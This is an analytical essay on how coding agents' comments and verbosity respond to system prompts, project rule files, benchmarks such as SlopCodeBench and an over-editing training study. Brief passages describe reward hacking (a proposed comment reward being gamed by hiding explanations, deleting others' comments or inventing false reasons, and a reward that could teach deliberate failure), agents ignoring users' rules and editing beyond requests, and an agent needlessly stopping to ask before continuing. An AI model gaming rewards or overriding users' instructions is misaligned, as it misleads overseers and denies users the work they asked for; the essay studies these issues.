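GPT-5.5 still had separate settings for reasoning effort and verbosity. For GPT-6, OpenAI puts more emphasis on instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, heavily formatted answers and may repeat the same phrases across sessions, and it recommends describing the desired style in the prompt. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default, so OpenAI advises developers to reconsider old instructions like "be concise". The settings it tells them to remove don't include verbosity.

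Google offers a similar setting for reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends setting the thinking level to low and adding an instruction like "think silently" to get faster answers from Gemini 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking level can be low, medium or high. Gemini 4 seems to have no comparable public guide, so it is unclear whether its thinking level also changes the length of its replies.

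### From too many updates to too few

Opus 5 tends to narrate its work at length, but Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates than Fable 5 did, especially during long series of tool calls and at higher effort, when people might expect more narration. Users may see nothing for several minutes, or get a final message that covers only the last step.

A developer may conclude that a model wrote nothing between tool calls when its updates were only hidden. Anthropic sends Fable 5.1's short updates in the same format as its reasoning, and the default display setting hides them. Anthropic has added a trial setting that shows the updates without the rest of the reasoning.

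Prompts written for earlier Claude models can also lead Fable 5.1 to give too few updates. Those earlier models interrupted their work with so many updates that some developers added lines like "hold all findings for the final response". Fable 5.1 already writes few updates, so such a line makes the problem worse. Anthropic advises removing these lines before asking for more updates. Its general prompting advice is also to remove any instruction to keep the text between tool calls brief, which would include the 25-word limit if a developer had copied it from Claude Code.

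How much a model needs to write also depends on the product's interface. If the interface hides command output, Fable 5.1 may run a command to "show" the user something that never appears on the screen. Anthropic recommends telling the model what the user can see, so that it can put the important parts in its reply. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 still has a section on keeping users informed during long turns, and its *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also covers progress updates.

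GPT-6.2 has a related problem. During long tasks, it can carry shorthand from its reasoning, or from messages between agents, into its final answer. Someone who hasn't followed the work may not understand the shorthand, particularly if the interface collapses the earlier updates. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to treat the final answer as the user's first look at the work and to write it from scratch, without copying the reasoning or its style.

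This is a documented case of reasoning text affecting what users read, the third of the four routes by which conversational habits might reach code comments. OpenAI describes the effect only for final answers, but its suggested instruction also covers "all other human-facing material", which would include comments in a shared file.

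## Claude Code's rule on comments, before and after July 2026

The 25-word limit of April 2026 applied only to Claude Code's messages to users. For code comments, the system prompt had a stricter rule, which Anthropic quoted when it announced a replacement on 24 July 2026. The old rule was to "default to writing no comments", keep any comment to one short line, and never write a docstring of several paragraphs. The same passage prohibited planning and analysis documents unless the user asked for them.

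For the newest models, the replacement is a single sentence instructing the agent to write code that reads like the surrounding code and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". If one in twenty lines of a file is a comment, about one in twenty of the lines the agent adds should be too.

### Why Anthropic dropped the old rule

Anthropic's staff had read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code and found contradictory instructions within a single request, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". These instructions came from the system prompt, users, and *skills*, which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder.

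Suppose a hospital programmer asks for a function that calculates doses, with a comment beside each limit explaining the medical reason for it. Some of those reasons won't fit on one short line, so the agent has to disobey either the user or the system prompt.

Users sometimes noticed the conflict. Big Machine, a newsletter for programmers, reported that Claude Code had been leaving out comments. Its author assumed that a forgotten instruction was responsible. Then, apparently in spring 2026, the agent asked the author to confirm a request for comments because it contradicted the "coding harness", the software that surrounds the model. The author had once found Claude Code "super verbose", so the old rule may well have worked in this case.

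Anthropic describes the old rule as a trade-off. Without it, many of the comments that older models wrote would have been incorrect. In August, most users complained instead about comments that were often true but unnecessary. The company thinks its newer models have enough judgement to decide when a comment is needed.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, two of the people behind the change. Shihipar said that "do not" instructions affect Claude very strongly, which makes it confusing when the user later asks for the opposite. Wu objected that some of the old instructions were right about 90 percent of the time, but the model received them every time.

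### Which models kept it

Anthropic introduced the new sentence as part of a change that removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Shihipar also mentioned Opus 4.8, and Wu said that older models still had the full prompt.

*Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, from Product Compass, gives word counts from prompts its author captured. For Opus 4.8, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69 percent cut) or 514 with it off (81 percent), so Anthropic's figure fits the version without memory. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still had a 2,094-word prompt that included "don't write comments". So in July 2026, two people using Claude Code on the same project could have had opposite defaults on comments if they chose different models.

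Shihipar expected future models to get the short prompt too, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced whether Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 got it. It also doesn't seem to have announced any further change to the sentence about comment density by December 2026.

### What "no measurable loss" measured

Anthropic reports that the shorter prompt caused "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". Wu told Willison that those evaluations mainly check whether Claude makes the right decisions, fully fixes the bugs and passes all the tests. An agent could therefore write three times as many comments and get the same score.

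The team also builds behavioural tests from users' complaints. Wu's examples were Claude telling people it was time to sleep, and Claude stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu acknowledged that these tests don't cover everything. Neither Wu nor the July post mentions a test for excessive comments, though one may exist.

The claim also concerns the whole cut, and the comment rule, unlike the April word limits, has no published test of its own. No outside study seems to have compared the old and new instructions either. The post therefore gives good reason to think the agent still fixes bugs as well as before, but almost no information about the comments it writes.

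OpenAI has had similar results with shorter prompts. According to guidance that Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by about 10 to 15 percent on a sample of OpenAI's internal coding tests and reduced token use by 41 to 66 percent. This supports cutting prompts in general but doesn't show which instructions are safe to remove.

### An agent that copies its own comments

Matching the surrounding code is good practice in a project that people wrote. It is riskier when the agent wrote that code, because the agent then copies its own habits as if they were the project's conventions. An empty project has no code to match, so the first file reflects the model's default habits.

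In the August discussion of Opus 5, one user reported building part of a hobby app with Opus and Fable over a couple of weekends. After about 30 commits, the model was apparently prompting its subagents to copy the "existing verbose comment style of the codebase", a style it had started. The user reviewed the code and found almost three lines of comments for every line of code. Rewriting and deleting the comments used up a day's worth of tokens.

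Exact copying would only keep the ratio where it was. For the ratio to rise, the agent has to comment a little more heavily than the code it is imitating. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A file has 1,000 lines, 50 of them comments, so its ratio is 5 percent. Each change adds 25 percent to the file's length, and the new lines have 1.2 times the file's current comment ratio. The first change adds 250 lines at 6 percent, or 15 comments, and the file now has 65 comments in 1,250 lines, or 5.2 percent. If *r* is the ratio before a change, the ratio afterwards is

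$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r + 0.25 \times 1.2\,r}{1.25} = 1.04\,r$$

The ratio grows by 4 percent with every change, and because each change starts from the result of the one before, the growth compounds.

Now suppose that the agent aims for a fixed 5 percent, whatever the file looks like, and overshoots just as much. Its new lines always have 6 percent comments, and the formula becomes

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r + 0.25 \times 0.06}{1.25} = 0.8\,r + 0.012$$

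| Changes made | Ratio when the agent matches the file | Ratio with a fixed target of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| 20 | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| 30 | 16.2% | 6.0% |

With a fixed target, the ratio settles at 6 percent despite the same error. A fixed target also reduces the ratio in a file that already has too many comments. Starting from 16 percent, ten changes would bring it down to about 7 percent. The old instruction was in effect a fixed target of zero, so it lowered the ratio no matter how many comments the file already had.

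These numbers exaggerate the speed, because 30 such changes would make the file about 800 times as long. The ratio depends mostly on how much the code has grown, and code that grew tenfold in this way would have about one and a half times its original ratio. Copying with a small overshoot therefore can't explain the hobby app by itself, since at 4 percent a change, the ratio would take 69 changes to rise from 5 to 75 percent. The agent probably wrote a lot of comments from the start, or overshot by much more than a fifth.

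We also don't know whether the new instruction contributed to this. The user didn't say which system prompt the model had or when the work began, and a model may imitate the style of existing code without being told to. The model's message to its subagents is still a good example of the fourth route, imitation of comments already in the file.

Users' own instructions can make the process harder to reverse. The user who complained in *Cursor ignores my user and project rules around code comments* had also told the model not to delete existing comments or docstrings. This rule sensibly protects explanations written by people, but it also protects the comments the model added earlier.

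A fixed number doesn't suit every file, though. A program that implements a bank's payment rules needs more explanation than one that displays a list of names. A better standard would describe the purpose of comments, as Anthropic does in its sample instruction for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to comment only where the logic isn't self-evident. That standard applies to any file, although the model still has to judge what is self-evident.

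### Whether agents obey rules against comments

Claude Code reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Many people have put rules about comments there, with very different results.

Several users in the August discussion said their instructions failed to change how Claude wrote comments. One had tried both short rules and long guides, putting them in CLAUDE.md, a separate file and the agent's memory, at reasoning levels from medium to maximum. That user found that Opus 5 disregarded all of them. Another said that Claude followed other conventions but ignored any rule about comments. A third had Claude clean up its comments and save a note to write fewer, but said that it wrote too many again the next time.

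Another user had no such trouble. The rule in this person's CLAUDE.md is that comments are evil and allowed only when there is a real need to explain why. But the user also reads what Claude writes, has it correct bad comments, and works in a codebase with few comments for Claude to copy. Any of these could have caused the good result.

Differences between codebases might explain part of the disagreement. A rule against comments is compatible with an instruction to match the existing code when that code has few comments, but conflicts with it when the code has many. The same rule could therefore work for one person and fail for another. No published experiment seems to have varied the rule and the existing comments separately.

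Controlled tests of other conventions suggest that agents don't generally ignore these files. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Claude Code usually followed the outdated file, even though it pointed out the conflict with the code in 79 of 80 runs. The paper's explanation is that the agent's software delivers the file as an instruction, introduced with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior", while the existing code arrives as tool output, which models learn to give less authority.

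On this account, a rule in CLAUDE.md should override both the surrounding comments and Claude Code's default of matching them. But in these tests, agents did a single short task in a small project and chose between clear alternatives, such as `print` or a logging package for messages. "Don't write redundant comments" is harder to follow because a model may not classify its own comment as redundant.

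The paper recommends a sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree. In a project full of unwanted comments, an agent could read that sentence as permission to keep adding them, whatever CLAUDE.md specifies.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) came closer to testing rules on comments. In 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6, the agent worked on web applications with instructions to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit. Without the instruction, the marker appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so its presence is a clear sign that the agent followed the instruction.

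Some sessions also had a second instruction file that forbade comments inside function bodies, apart from documentation. That rule contradicted the request for the marker but had no detectable effect on how often the agent wrote it. The statistical analysis favoured "no effect" by a factor of at least ten. The agent evidently followed a specific request for a comment, with a reason attached, over a general rule against comments. But McMillan didn't count other comments, so the rule may have reduced those.

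Neither the length of the instruction file (25 to 500 lines) nor the position of the instruction in it made a detectable difference. The agent became less reliable as it wrote more functions in a session. The odds that it included the marker fell by about 5.6 percent with each further function. If it began at 95 percent and the odds fell steadily, it would reach 89 percent by the sixteenth function. The real decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and McMillan found it only while analysing the results. The finding still gives some support to users who say that Claude forgets their rules as a session goes on.

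Anthropic recommends telling Claude what to do rather than what not to do, and giving the reason. For comments, that might mean writing "Put the history of a change in the commit message, because people who read this file haven't seen our conversation". Unlike "No change notes", this gives the model somewhere else to put the text. The advice is general, and Anthropic doesn't report testing it on code comments.

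### Cleaning up afterwards

People who can't prevent the comments can remove them later, most simply by asking the agent to review the comments it has just added. One user in the August discussion needs only a remark like "Come on, the comments", and Claude then corrects its recent additions quite well according to the long-term instructions, though the same instructions never work while it is writing the code. When another user told Claude to drop the comments from the current changes, it only trimmed them slightly.

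A second pass might work better than a rule for at least two reasons. The request is recent, whereas the agent read CLAUDE.md at the start of the session. And if the model uses comments to plan its next lines, a second pass, unlike a ban, lets it keep them until the code is written, then removes them before anyone else has to read them. However, a second pass takes extra time and tokens, and someone has to remember to ask for it.

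The programmer jkendall327 found a cheaper method for Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept adding pointless comments however firmly the instructions forbade them. The models did obey an instruction to begin each of their comments with "AI:". A script could then find and delete the marked comments with this regular expression:

```text
\s*//\s*AI:.*\r?\n?
```

The pattern needs care. The `\s*` at the beginning matches line breaks as well as spaces, so a tool that searches the whole file at once can join two lines that should stay separate. Take this invented example:

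```csharp
    // The bank suspends shops that retry too often.
    // AI: Stop if we have already retried
    if (retries > 0) return;
    Charge(card);
```

After the deletion, it becomes:

```csharp
    // The bank suspends shops that retry too often.    if (retries > 0) return;
    Charge(card);
```

The check on retries is now part of a comment, so the program ignores it and charges the card again. A safer pattern would match slashes only when nothing but spaces or tabs comes before them on the line, though it would miss comments that follow code.

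Even a correct script deletes the model's useful comments along with the useless ones. It also misses any comments the model didn't mark, and McMillan's results suggest a long session would have some. But as long as the prefixes remain in the file, they distinguish the agent's comments from people's, so someone could count both kinds over several weeks and see whether the agent's share was growing.

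Automatic checks can enforce a rule without relying on the model's memory. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a *hook* for anything Claude must not do. A hook is a script that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as before editing a file, and the script can block the action. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a test of ContextCov, a tool that turns a project's written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 percent with the checks and 67.0 percent when the rules were only in the prompt. Those rules weren't specifically about comments.

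Scripts are best at catching faults that have a recognisable form. A script could reject a comment that contains "as discussed" or cites PLAN.md when the shared project has no such file. It could also block a change if comments make up more than, say, a fifth of the added lines, which would break the cycle of the agent copying its own earlier comments. It couldn't distinguish a "Sort by start time" that merely repeats the code from one that is the only clue to how an algorithm works. A strict limit might also lead the agent to drop a long, useful explanation and keep several short, useless ones, so a person or a second model would still have to review the changes that pass.

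## Code that grows with each edit: SlopCodeBench and the over-editing experiment

The hobby app with almost three lines of comments for every line of code comes from one user's report, and nobody recorded how it got that way. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a controlled setting by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs, though it measured excess code rather than comments.

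### Programs built in stages

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem is to build a tool for searching source code. At first the tool only has to search Python files for exact text or regular expressions. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. The specifications describe only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organise the code. It never sees the tests.

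The agent starts a new session at each checkpoint. It receives the new specification and the project folder containing its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation.

Orlanski and colleagues define verbosity as

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are flagged, duplicated or both}}{\text{all lines of code}}$$

A program flags lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code. One such pattern is working out a minimum by hand:

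```python
if price < limit:
    charge = price
else:
    charge = limit
```

Python can do this in one line with `charge = min(price, limit)`. Duplicated lines repeat the structure of other code in the program. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 0.35.

A second measure, *erosion*, shows how much of a program's complexity is in overcomplicated functions. Each function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of decisions it contains, plus one) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which weighs 16 × 10 = 160, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, which weigh 4 × 4 = 16 each. Its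 erosion is 160 / 320 = 0.5.

### Comments in the verbosity score

The verbosity score probably captures little or nothing about comments. Orlanski and colleagues don't list their 137 rules. Snorkel AI's online leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, now reports 205 rules and shows six examples, which cover loops, comparisons, nested conditions and similar constructs. Such rules match the form of code, but recognising a comment that merely restates the code requires comparing its meaning with the line below.

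The post that introduced *SlopCodeBench* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, in which a language model also judged the code by 45 criteria, including "narration comments". The judge flagged many more passages at each new checkpoint, but the post gives no separate figure for comments, and the current formula doesn't use a judge.

Adding comments might even improve the current score. The early version left them out of the line count, but the paper doesn't specify whether the current one does. If comments count as lines and no rule flags them, adding 50 lines of comments to the 200-line program would lower its verbosity from 0.35 to 0.28.

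### Growth through duplication

No model solved any problem from start to finish. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8 percent of checkpoints. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues also computed quality scores for 473 Python projects on GitHub, using up to 30 randomly chosen commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
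|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose from start to end | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
| Erosion rose from start to end | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The agents' code was about 2.3 times as verbose as the human projects. Verbosity rose in most human projects too, but much more slowly. The speeds are hard to compare because the steps differ. An agent adds a whole new feature at each step, while a step in a human project is the gap between two sampled commits. A new feature also changes the average of a small, young program more than it would in a large, old one. Some human duplication is deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each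 family of models.

The agents' code grew more verbose almost entirely through duplication. Over a run, duplicated code rose by 96 percent relative to the size of the program. The density of patterns flagged as wasteful rose by only 0.3 percent, since the agents had written them at about the same rate from the start.

In a problem called forge, for example, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines at the first checkpoint to 240 by the eighth. The first version used a standard Python module to read command-line options, but the later one read them itself, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. A short helper function could have replaced all fourteen branches.

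### What the missing conversation rules out

The agent starts each checkpoint without the earlier conversation, so that conversation can't explain the growth. The remaining explanations are the model's own habits, the code it finds in the folder, and the specification's growing demands. A program that supports six languages will contain more similar code than one that supports a single language.

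Text from the agent's own messages and reasoning could still carry over within a checkpoint. The specification could also prompt a change note. The specification for the search tool's second checkpoint begins "Extend your code searcher to support JavaScript and C++ source files", and a model could easily turn that into a comment like "Now also supports C++". Researchers could count such comments in the saved programs, but no one seems to have published a count.

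### Prompts that ask for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to improve the code written by three GPT models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, such as heavy nesting, needless checks and "Extra comments that a human wouldn't add". It also includes an instruction to write appropriate documentation. The "plan-first" prompt contains most of the same list, plus instructions to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards. The table shows the effect of the anti-slop prompt.

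| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | $0.66 → $0.73 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | $0.72 → $0.90 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | $1.51 → $1.68 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to a third" for both measures. That matches the verbosity results, but erosion fell by 34 to 57 percent in these whole-run averages, and another passage reports a reduction of up to 62.3 percent.

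The two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1 percent on average. The share of checkpoints passed fell by 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5 passed 18 checkpoints instead of 29. GPT-5.4 passed 18 instead of 21, a difference that could easily be chance, since there was only one run with each prompt.

Even with the two prompts, code quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with.

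This result suggests that the growth comes more from habits the model has in every session, such as adding another branch where a helper function would do, than from copying existing code. If an agent amplified the style of the existing code, as in the self-copying loop described earlier, a cleaner start should also have slowed the growth, but it mostly didn't. The evidence is indirect because the prompt was present at every checkpoint and affected the new code as well as the old. A more direct test would tidy half of the programs midway and compare how fast the two halves grew afterwards. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately never replaced an agent's code, because they wanted each agent to build on its own early decisions.

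### Results for newer models

The leaderboard has results for several newer models as of November 2026, though not for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.16 | 0.56 | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.23 | 0.70 | 14.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.24 | 0.47 | 13.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.24 | 0.50 | 12.8% |
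| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.35 | 0.70 | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.36 | 0.75 | 13.3% |

At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra writes code that is less verbose than the average human project (0.19), but its erosion is still well above the human average of 0.34. Both Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote cleaner code at higher effort settings.

These comparisons need caution because the leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run. One of its GPT-5.4 rows matches the paper's anti-slop run, so some of the newer models may also have been run with a similar prompt. The scores also depend on the current set of rules. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Snorkel AI gave what appears to be the same Opus 4.7 run a verbosity of 0.357, and it now scores 0.481. The leaderboard's scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one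 checkpoint to the next.

### The over-editing experiment

SlopCodeBench has no correct answer for how long a program should be. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by starting with correct programs and breaking them. They took 400 short Python functions from the BigCodeBench benchmark, put one or two small bugs in each, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and kept only the functions that then failed their tests. The smallest repair is to reverse those bugs, which in half of the cases means changing a single token.

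They measured excess change by counting the tokens that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into another (the Levenshtein distance), divided by the length of the longer version. If C is the broken function, G the original and M the model's repair, then

$$\text{excess} = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Suppose a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token. The smallest repair has a distance of 0.01. If the model replaces 20 tokens, including the wrong one, its distance is 0.20 and its excess over the smallest repair is 0.19. If it corrects the token and adds 100 tokens of extra checks, the distance is 101/200, or about 0.5.

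In one case that needed a one-line correction, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, mostly to validate and convert the input. Its version and the one-line correction passed the same five tests. Across all 400 functions, GPT-5.5 without reasoning repaired 80.8 percent with an average excess of 0.30, while Opus 4.7 repaired 91.8 percent with an average excess of 0.07. Large edits were not necessary for success, and reasoning did not reliably reduce them.

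Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of repairs without knowing the scores. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the one with the lower excess 95 percent of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 contained unnecessary changes and 17 were reasonable alternatives.

Adding the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell for every model and setting. The share of successful repairs also rose by 2.3 percentage points, whereas the prompts for restraint in SlopCodeBench seemed to lower correctness. In the over-editing experiment, however, the original code was correct except for the bug, so a model that preserved it was already close to the right answer. Preserving existing code doesn't guarantee this when an agent is adding a feature.

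*Precise Debugging Benchmark* found that models can over-edit code even when told to make minimal repairs. Models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76 percent of tests, but fewer than 45 percent of their edits were necessary.

### Training a model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues next tried to train the restraint into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They broke 4,141 programs in the same way and compared four methods:

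- SFT on the smallest repairs, which a program produced by undoing the damage.
- SFT on the model's own work, using up to three of the smallest successful repairs out of eight attempts.
- DPO, with the smallest successful repair as the preferred answer and the largest as the rejected one.
- RL, with a reward for successful repairs that change little.

The over-editing experiment tested each model on the kinds of bug it had trained on and on 20 new kinds. It also used LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, to check whether training had damaged the model's general programming ability. The untrained model scored 32.6 percent on LiveCodeBench.

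| Training | Repaired, familiar bugs | Excess, familiar bugs | Repaired, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on smallest repairs | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| SFT on own repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| RL | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The first model had apparently learnt to reverse particular kinds of damage rather than to edit carefully. The other three handled new bugs about equally well, but RL produced the smallest edits and was the only method that didn't weaken the model elsewhere. SFT on the model's own repairs also generalised in a second comparison, with exactly one bug per program. It matched RL's success rate on new bugs with somewhat larger edits, while DPO made smaller edits but repaired fewer programs. Zhu and colleagues also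 used a learning rate ten times lower for RL than for the other methods and didn't search widely for the best settings, which may account for some of the difference in lost ability.

This result differs from that of Boggia's experiment on epanorthosis (the "not X but Y" construction), where SFT worked and DPO failed. One possible reason is that the construction looks much the same wherever it occurs, while the right edit depends on the bug.

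The RL reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.1 - \text{excess} & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

A successful repair with an excess of 0.05 scores 0.05, but one with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is lower than the score for failing. A model could therefore learn to fail on bugs that it can repair only with a large rewrite. In the experiment, though, the model's overall success rate didn't fall.

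When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model repaired 73.5 percent of the new bugs with an excess of 0.189, almost four times as much as with the full reward. This supports the view that rewarding only passing tests does not encourage brevity. Training a fairly small adapter instead of the whole model worked nearly as well, so Zhu and colleagues regard minimal editing as a stylistic preference rather than a new skill. The preference also carried over to real bugs in Java, where the model's average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, but it repaired only about 7 percent of the bugs both before and after training.

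### When a small edit is the wrong one

The functions in this experiment averaged about ten lines, and the models answered a single request outside any larger project. Agents in current products may behave better. Simon Willison said he had not seen the problem in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. He was commenting in *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, an April 2026 Hacker News thread about an earlier version of the work. Another reader said programmers used to be told to tidy code whenever they worked on it, but seldom did.

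This suggests a conflict between the two studies. The main function in forge became so long because Opus 4.7 kept adding to it. Replacing the fourteen branches with a helper function would have been a large edit, but the right one. A model trained to change as little as possible might add two more branches for the eighth option. Zhu and colleagues limit their claims to local repairs for this reason, but a company that used their reward for all programming tasks could reduce over-editing and make duplication worse.

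In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found that models make more and larger edits to another model's code than to their own. An agent might therefore rewrite a colleague's sound function and leave its own repetitive one alone. The researchers reduced the excessive editing with a two-term reward.

### What a reward for comments would have to measure

The over-editing reward can't improve comments because it removes them before comparing the two versions. Including them wouldn't be enough, since there is no known smallest set of correct comments for a program. Penalizing the comment ratio wouldn't be enough either, because the ratio counts useful and useless comments alike.

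A better reward would measure what comments tell a later reader. Researchers could write questions about each program, such as "Why does this function divide by 30?", and have a second model answer them using only the finished file. If the program passes its tests, its reward could be

$$R = \text{share of questions answered correctly} - \lambda \times \text{number of comment tokens}$$

Suppose the second model can answer six of ten questions from the code alone, and λ is 0.002. Without comments, the program scores 0.60. If a 20-token comment about the contract lets the model answer two more questions, the score rises to 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76. A ten-token comment that restates the code, or a ten-token reasoning note that doesn't help the model answer more questions, lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.58.

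A model could game this reward by moving its explanations into log messages or very long variable names, where they wouldn't count as comments. It could delete other people's comments that no question covers. If the questions were predictable, it could write comments that only answer them. It could also invent a plausible reason, such as a contract that doesn't exist, and sometimes guess right. Researchers would need varied, hidden questions and a separate penalty for false statements.

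If the model were rewarded only for the improvement that its comments bring, it could increase its reward by writing cryptic code, which leaves more for the comments to explain.

The penalty per token again risks making the prose too dense. Clark and colleagues showed that such a penalty can teach a model to drop words that readers find helpful. A language model acting as the reader might also understand a compressed comment that a human programmer would not, so people would have to answer some of the questions. The reward should apply only to the finished file, so that a model that plans in comments can write them while it works and delete them at the end.
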